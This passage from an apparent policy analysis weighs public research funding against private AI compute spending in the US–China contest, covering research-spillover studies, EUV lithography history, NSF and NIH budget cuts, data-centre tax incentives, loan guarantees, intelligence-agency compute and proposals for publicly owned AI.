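In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) are more positive. They studied 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015. Their method relies on military budgets rising and falling for political reasons, such as the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and on some industries always depending on those budgets more than others. If private research grows more in aerospace than in textiles after the military budget increases, the public money is probably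 the cause.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" finds that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads companies in the same industry to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. In American aerospace, about $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led companies to spend about $1.9 billion more on their own research. The effect on productivity was small. An increase in defence research equal to one percent of an industry's output would raise the industry's productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06% a year. The paper's French data were too imprecise to confirm this effect.

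The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Moretti and colleagues look mostly at what happens soon after the money arrives. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research rises after an increase in defence research, peaking at 85 cents per dollar after about five years, but the rise later reverses. For civilian research, the peak is only 20 cents. Moretti and colleagues caution that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, so their results are no reason to prefer it.

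### How long the benefits take

Jones and Summers cite evidence that companies usually bring a new product to market within a few years of paying for the research, whereas academic research takes about 20 years to affect productivity in the relevant industry. Some uses come sooner, with American patents appearing on average six years after the scientific papers they directly build on.

The table projects the effects of an increase in civilian research funding in October 2026, the start of fiscal year 2027, using the pattern that Fieldhouse and Mertens found.

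| Effect | Years after the increase | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending barely changes | First 1.5 | Until spring 2028 |
| More people work in research | 3–8 | 2029–2034 |
| Spending peaks | About 6 | About 2032 |
| Companies obtain more valuable patents | 7–13 | 2033–2039 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering peak | About 10 | About 2036 |
| Business productivity is clearly higher | 8–15 | 2034–2041 |

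Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027. A data centre approved today could be running before most of this research money is spent. If the contest ends by 2030, a general increase in science funding will come too late to affect it. Research on AI methods is an exception, because a developer can use a better training method in its next model. So is work that already has staff and equipment and lacks only money.

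If the contest lasts into the 2040s, basic research would instead be a better investment than compute, because today's chips will be scrap by the early 2030s, about when the research would start to produce returns.

### Who gains from published science

Published research helps other countries too. Moretti and colleagues found that extra government research in the American chemical industry leads German chemical companies to do more research. Their data cover only OECD members, most of which are American allies. But Chinese researchers can read the same journals, and Jones and Summers note that China benefits from discoveries in rich countries, though usually later. In the lead formula's illustrative case, open research shortened the leader's lead by 1.7 months.

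The country that does the research may still keep an advantage. It trains people, as the increase in doctorates shows. Those people also gain tacit skill, the practical knowledge that they pick up at the bench and rarely write down. And companies near the laboratory may hear about a result before it is published:

home head start = month a rival can use the result − month home companies use it

Suppose researchers publish a method in month 9 and a rival takes six months to reproduce it, until month 15. Home companies have a 12-month head start if they begin using the method in month 3, but only one month if they begin in month 14. Public research therefore does more for security in a country that adopts new technology quickly, as Ding would expect.

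None of these economic studies measures whether the country that pays for the research keeps such an edge over a rival, but the history of one technology partly answers that question.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest circuits on today's AI chips. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of that used in the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors.

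In the 1980s, researchers at the Japanese company NTT, Bell Labs and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed that the idea could work. Livermore already had experience with X-ray mirrors from its government-funded laser research. When federal money for the project ended in 1996, Intel led a group of companies that paid Livermore and two other national laboratories about $250 million to continue the work. The laboratories completed a full-scale prototype in 2001.

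No large American manufacturer turned the prototype into a product. The US government let ASML of the Netherlands join the project but kept out Nikon, its Japanese competitor. ASML then spent most of two decades making the machines reliable enough for factories, partly with investment from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Mass production began around 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments.

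China's lack of the machines is now one of the main reasons it cannot make enough advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China. The US government has influence over these sales because ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego and depends on other American parts.

The public research brought a strategic advantage, but it took three decades and depended on other decisions. The government chose which foreign company could take part, allies cooperated on export controls, and private companies paid for most of the development.

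The case also shows that tacit skill is hard to copy from documents. Much of the basic science has been public for decades, yet no other company sells a competing machine. But people can take the skill with them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

### The American and Chinese science budgets

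The White House has tried to cut civilian research sharply, but Congress mostly refused for 2026, and President Trump signed Congress's version in January (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*). NASA's science programmes received $7.25 billion, a cut of 1.1% (AIP, 2026, *The Week of Jan 5 2026*), and the Department of Energy's Office of Science received $8.4 billion, a small increase.

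The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, faces the largest proposed cut for 2027. The figures come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November analysis by an advocacy group:

| NSF budget | Amount | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | $8.75 billion | – |
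| President's request for 2027 | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House bill for 2027 | $7.0 billion | −20% |
| Senate bill for 2027 | $8.83 billion | +1% |

McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the House backed a 17% cut to NASA's science programmes, while the Senate proposed a modest increase. Congress had not settled the final amounts by early December, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

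These sums are far smaller than spending on the compute buildout. If each extra month of lead costs about $12 billion, the NSF's yearly budget would buy a leading AI laboratory about three more weeks of lead.

China, by contrast, is increasing its spending. Its National Bureau of Statistics put spending on basic research from all sources at about 250 billion yuan ($35 billion) in 2024, roughly a tenth more than in 2023. The central government budgeted a 10% increase in its science and technology spending for 2025, to about 398 billion yuan ($55 billion). American federal agencies alone spent $45–50 billion on basic research in 2023, so the United States was still ahead in dollars. But research costs less in China, and the gap will close quickly if both countries' trends continue.

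### Fewer grants and fewer students

New research funded by the NSF has fallen much more than the agency's total budget. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the foundation was more than $1 billion behind its usual pace of awards shortly before the fiscal year ended in September. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese science news report that draws on *Nature*'s reporting, put the expected number of new grants for the year at about 6,100, which is 46% below the 2021–2024 average and the lowest since the early 1980s.

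The report gives two main reasons for the fall. First, officials moved $1 billion into a central account that the ordinary grant programmes could not use. An NSF employee said most of it was for a programme on large challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Second, the NSF began paying for most grants upfront instead of year by year. A five-year grant of $100,000 a year used to take $100,000 from the first year's budget and now takes $500,000. Part of the fall should be temporary, because the foundation will owe less on old grants in later years.

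Money is also moving away from basic research within the foundation. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a commentary on science policy, calculates that the NSF's six traditional research divisions lost 16% of their funding between 2024 and 2026, while its newer technology division gained 46%. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $81 billion for the foundation over five years, or about $16 billion a year, nearly twice what Congress provided for 2026.

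The National Institutes of Health spent its full budget in both 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards each year and made them later. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, links these changes to staff cuts and lower enrolment in graduate programmes. Students who do not start a doctorate in 2026 will be missing from laboratories and companies in the early 2030s, even if Congress restores the money next year.

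### Compute as a research input

AI might shorten the long delay between funding and results. The American government's main attempt to do this is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to use AI to design and run experiments. The department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

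How much the mission can achieve depends on whether compute replaces scientists or makes them more useful. The government could train fewer scientists and buy more chips if compute replaces them, but if it makes them more useful, cutting their number would waste some of the chips.

Mathematics and theoretical computer science provide the best evidence that AI can replace scientists in part of their work. In October 2026, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of an algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Anthropic described the result in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. That month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a disproof of two similar assumptions, having simplified and strengthened a proof produced by another internal Anthropic model.

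The attack on HAWK, which one researcher and a model found in 60 hours, is the clearest example with a direct security use. In a field like this, more compute could give a government an advantage within days rather than decades. But the government would still need people who knew which systems to examine and how to repair them.

In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

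The objection is weaker in code-breaking, where an attack works whether or not anyone understands why. It is stronger for the spillovers that justify public funding, because researchers in other fields have to understand an idea before they can use it for something new, unless AI can do that as well. Students also learn by working on unsolved problems, so a country that left those problems to AI might train fewer people able to judge the results.

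Most sciences also need experiments, which take time however good the AI is. If a laboratory's AI proposes 1,000 new materials a week but its staff can make and test only 20, the laboratory gains little from more chips. Robots could increase the number tested, but somebody has to build and maintain them.

As with new weapons, faster discovery does not shorten the later steps. Most of the time spent developing EUV lithography went into making the machine reliable, so AI would have needed to speed up that work for the benefit to arrive much sooner.

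The president's 2027 budget request would concentrate the NSF's money on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission while cutting its total funding by more than half. That might work in mathematics, where fewer people with much more compute might produce as many results. It will probably not work in chemistry, biology and materials science, where AI's suggestions are of little use until trained people have tested them.

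## Whether public money adds to private compute spending

Companies do too little basic research because most of the benefit goes to other people. They have much less reason to hold back on data centres, because customers pay for the computing. A government that subsidises a data centre may therefore be paying for something a company would have built anyway. Additionality is economists' term for the extent to which public money causes spending that would not otherwise have happened.

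### What a tax break adds

In the Carnegie model, typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre. Suppose a state gives them to ten such sites, and companies would have built nine of the ten anyway. The state forgoes about $3.4 billion and gets one extra site:

public cost per extra site = incentive per site / share of sites that depend on it

| Share of sites that depend on the incentive | Public cost per extra 100-megawatt site |
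|---|---|
| 100% | $338 million |
| 50% | $676 million |
| 10% | $3.4 billion |
| 0% | No extra site at any price |

If only 10% of the subsidized capacity would not have been built without public money, the public pays nearly as much for each additional 100 megawatts as they cost to build, which was about $3.8 billion at Colossus 2. If all of it would have been built anyway, the money goes to the owners and the American lead over China does not change.

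Nobody knows what share of subsidised data-centre investment depends on the subsidy, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a reason to think it is low. In their model, a 5% rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5%. State tax incentives are worth about 3.4% of its value, so 2% more revenue would help the owner as much. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 alone, so only a project that was barely worth building would depend on the incentives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to "pause before offering subsidies for already well-financed projects", and they expect money spent on cheap electricity for data centres to be wasted.

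State incentives can also move a project from one state to another without adding to the national total. If Indiana wins a campus that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Indiana gains jobs and the country has the same number of chips. When chips are scarce, a subsidy that persuades one more company to order them may only delay another buyer's order. In that case, the United States gains compute only if the other buyer was abroad.

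Public money can do more where a shortage of equipment holds up many projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a plausible case for tax incentives, loans or purchase agreements that increase the supply of transformers, turbines and circuit breakers. Officials would first have to check that manufacturers lack investment, because a subsidy won't help much if manufacturers are short of skilled workers or materials instead.

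If approval is what delays a data centre, faster permits get it built sooner at little cost to the budget, but they don't add new sites. They don't help a site that is waiting for a transformer.

### How much private money is available

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company went ahead despite some investors' fears of an AI bubble. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each. They closed that day at $97.17, a price at which the sale would have raised about $14 billion more.

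Anthropic can raise $81.3 billion in a day, so it does not need a subsidy to buy chips. At Colossus 2's price, that sum would buy about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though Anthropic will spend some of it on other things.

The sale is weaker evidence about smaller companies. It is also weaker evidence about next year, because investors can change their minds quickly and the largest technology companies have already used most of their spare cash.

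### Tax credits and loan guarantees

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment (Lehane, 2025). He also wrote that OpenAI's Stargate programme already had over $400 billion of investment planned over three years and was ahead of schedule. Chip factories can claim 35% of their eligible investment. If all the Stargate investment had qualified at that rate, the credit would have cost the Treasury $140 billion for projects OpenAI had already announced. Some announced projects never get funded, so the credit might have rescued a few, but most of the money would probably have gone to projects that would have been built anyway.

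In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she said it would lower borrowing costs and let companies borrow more for each dollar of their own. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI seeks government backing to boost AI investments* (2025) reports that she suggested it because nobody knows how long AI data centres will last. She soon withdrew the suggestion.

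A guarantee costs the government little on the day it signs. It promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. The cost comes later, if at all. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing equipment and $2 billion on buildings and power, and borrows most of the money with a federal guarantee. Two years later demand for AI falls and the company defaults, still owing $7 billion. The equipment now sells for a fifth of what it cost, and the rest for three-quarters:

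government's loss = 7 − (0.2 × 8 + 0.75 × 2) = $3.9 billion

Ageing chips would lose value fastest in a slump, when many owners were trying to sell.

Spreading the guarantees over many companies would not reduce the risk much, because one slump could make them all default. If each loan had a 10% chance of default, 20 loans like this one would cost the government $7.8 billion on average. But it would be more likely to lose almost nothing in good years and up to $78 billion in a crash.

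### Computing for spies and soldiers

Intelligence agencies have a much better claim on public money. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for about $9 billion to buy advanced chips for them, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to agree, and officials were moving $800 million from other uses to get some computing capacity sooner. The request is large compared with the $81.9 billion requested for the whole National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

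US intelligence agencies can't rent ordinary commercial data centres for classified work, because their classified networks never connect to the public internet and run in separate data centres with stricter security. Companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre for this work, and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips also need liquid cooling and a great deal of power. Without enough of these chips, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. They could work on some problems on ordinary networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets.

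At Colossus 2's price, $9 billion would buy at most about 270,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of the American total at the end of 2025. That would barely change the lead, measured in months, but it would determine whether the agencies could use American models at all for their most secret work, something the lead formula does not measure. Even for this work, some private money comes before public money. Amazon, whose cloud runs most of the agencies' classified AI, announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services in 2025, presumably because it expected contracts to follow.

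The Pentagon has asked for considerably more, $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and secure data centres, according to ExecutiveGov. It also needs software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that an $87.6 billion emergency budget request in June included no dedicated money for the AI software that the president had just ordered the armed forces to adopt. Commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells this software, but he identifies a real gap, because an army gains little from a supercomputer if its commands can't afford the software to run on it.

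### Computing for universities

University laboratories and independent safety researchers often can't afford large AI experiments. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives them access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making the program permanent, according to Government Executive (2026).

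In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators. The new money pays for coordination, a shared website and user support. If the centre spent it all on chips, it could buy only about 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The resource therefore depends on what its partners provide, including more than 25 private ones by NSF's count. This arrangement costs the public little, but it is awkward for safety research because someone looking for dangerous flaws in a company's model may need that company's help to run the tests. Publicly owned chips would give researchers more independence, and a few thousand would support a lot of university research.

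In July, the White House promised $5 billion for AI in government-backed research. Total federal research funding, however, is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the money comes out of existing grants, researchers will get more computing but no more support overall.

### Publicly owned AI

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a far bigger public role, in which the government would own and operate some of its cloud infrastructure, data and models and regulate private AI companies like utilities. The paper argues that a contractor could otherwise withhold a critical service over a political disagreement, and it cites Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. It also argues that expert public employees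 could better judge contractors' offers, and that if a new model turned out to be dangerous, the first people to encounter it would be accountable to the public.

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, rejects nearly all of this. The paper expects staff who believe in the mission to cost less, but he calls the idea of affordable AI experts absurd given what private laboratories pay. He thinks it makes no sense for the government to train frontier models in parallel with industry. The Department of Energy and the NSF have run successful supercomputers for decades by working with contractors. He also asks when a major technology company has ever withheld a product from the government over policy.

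Events in 2026 partly answer that question. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demand for the right to put its models to "any lawful use", the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain threat. The NSA kept using an Anthropic model only because the White House chief of staff authorised it. So the worry about dependence is reasonable, although the Pentagon's decision endangered the NSA's access at least as much as Anthropic's terms did. Lockwood is more convincing on cost, because the Pentagon has made agreements with several other large companies, and keeping a choice of suppliers is much cheaper than building a government frontier model.

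### If private investment collapses

A country that relies on private investors for a strategic technology could lose much of its advantage when they lose interest. In the illustrative case from the lead formula, the leader has five times the rival's compute and a lead of 13.7 months. Suppose the leader's companies add no compute for a year while the rival's compute still grows 2.5-fold, and methods improve equally on both sides. The compute gap falls from 5 to 2, and

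lead = log(2 × 2) / log(7.5) ≈ 0.69 years, or 8.3 months

The leader loses more than five months. A slump would hurt Chinese companies too, but the Chinese state pays for more of its country's buildout and might keep funding it.

This is the best security argument for being ready to spend public money on compute in general, but it supports spending after a collapse much more than spending now. In a boom, a government order mostly takes chips from another buyer, while in a slump it could keep factories and construction crews working after private customers cancelled. Chips and half-finished data centres would also be cheap.

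Promising a rescue in advance would encourage risky lending, because lenders who expect the government to repay them have less reason to refuse a bad loan. The government could avoid much of this problem by buying data centres from bankrupt owners, because shareholders and lenders would still take their losses while the computing continued. But it would then own ageing chips and face a large bill to replace them.

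The case for a rescue would also depend on why investors had left. If AI had stopped improving, there would be less reason to want a lead in compute. Public money would make sense only if the chips were still valuable for security but could no longer earn back their cost.

### Favours in the name of competition with China

Critics say that companies use the contest with China to win favours they would want anyway. Lehane does rely heavily on that contest in his letter, where he warns of an "electron gap" between the United States and China and presents public loans to manufacturers as a way to counter China. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was preparing the ground for government guarantees, and that its debts and circular deals with other companies might endanger the whole economy.

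*How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that the rescue has already begun. It uses the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help companies through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Its main example of a covert bailout is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits. The Senate passed the bill in November 2026 and sent it to the House. Raskin, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, also calls the bill the start of an AI bailout in *Comments from the Editors* (2026), and objects that it would remove environmental laws that require public input.

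Calling faster permits a "bailout" is loose, because they would not repay anyone if a data centre failed. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also give a more worrying example. In the summer the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules. They argue that this makes it easier to package risky loans and sell them throughout the financial system. More people would then lose money in a crash, and the government would find it harder to refuse a rescue.

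The day after Friar's remarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for chip factories and had not formally applied for any. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, had already ruled out a federal bailout, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

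The written record mostly supports Altman. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee accuses OpenAI of seeking guarantees that could prop up its data centres, but Lehane had asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers. However, PYMNTS reports that in a September 2025 paper OpenAI also recommended guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost, so such a guarantee would come close to the one Altman said he did not want.

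A company with a financial stake can still be right about what the country needs. The public loans Lehane requested for transformer manufacturers would relieve a shortage that delays many projects, including ones unrelated to AI. The tax credit he requested for data centres would mainly benefit companies that were already building them, regardless of competition with China.
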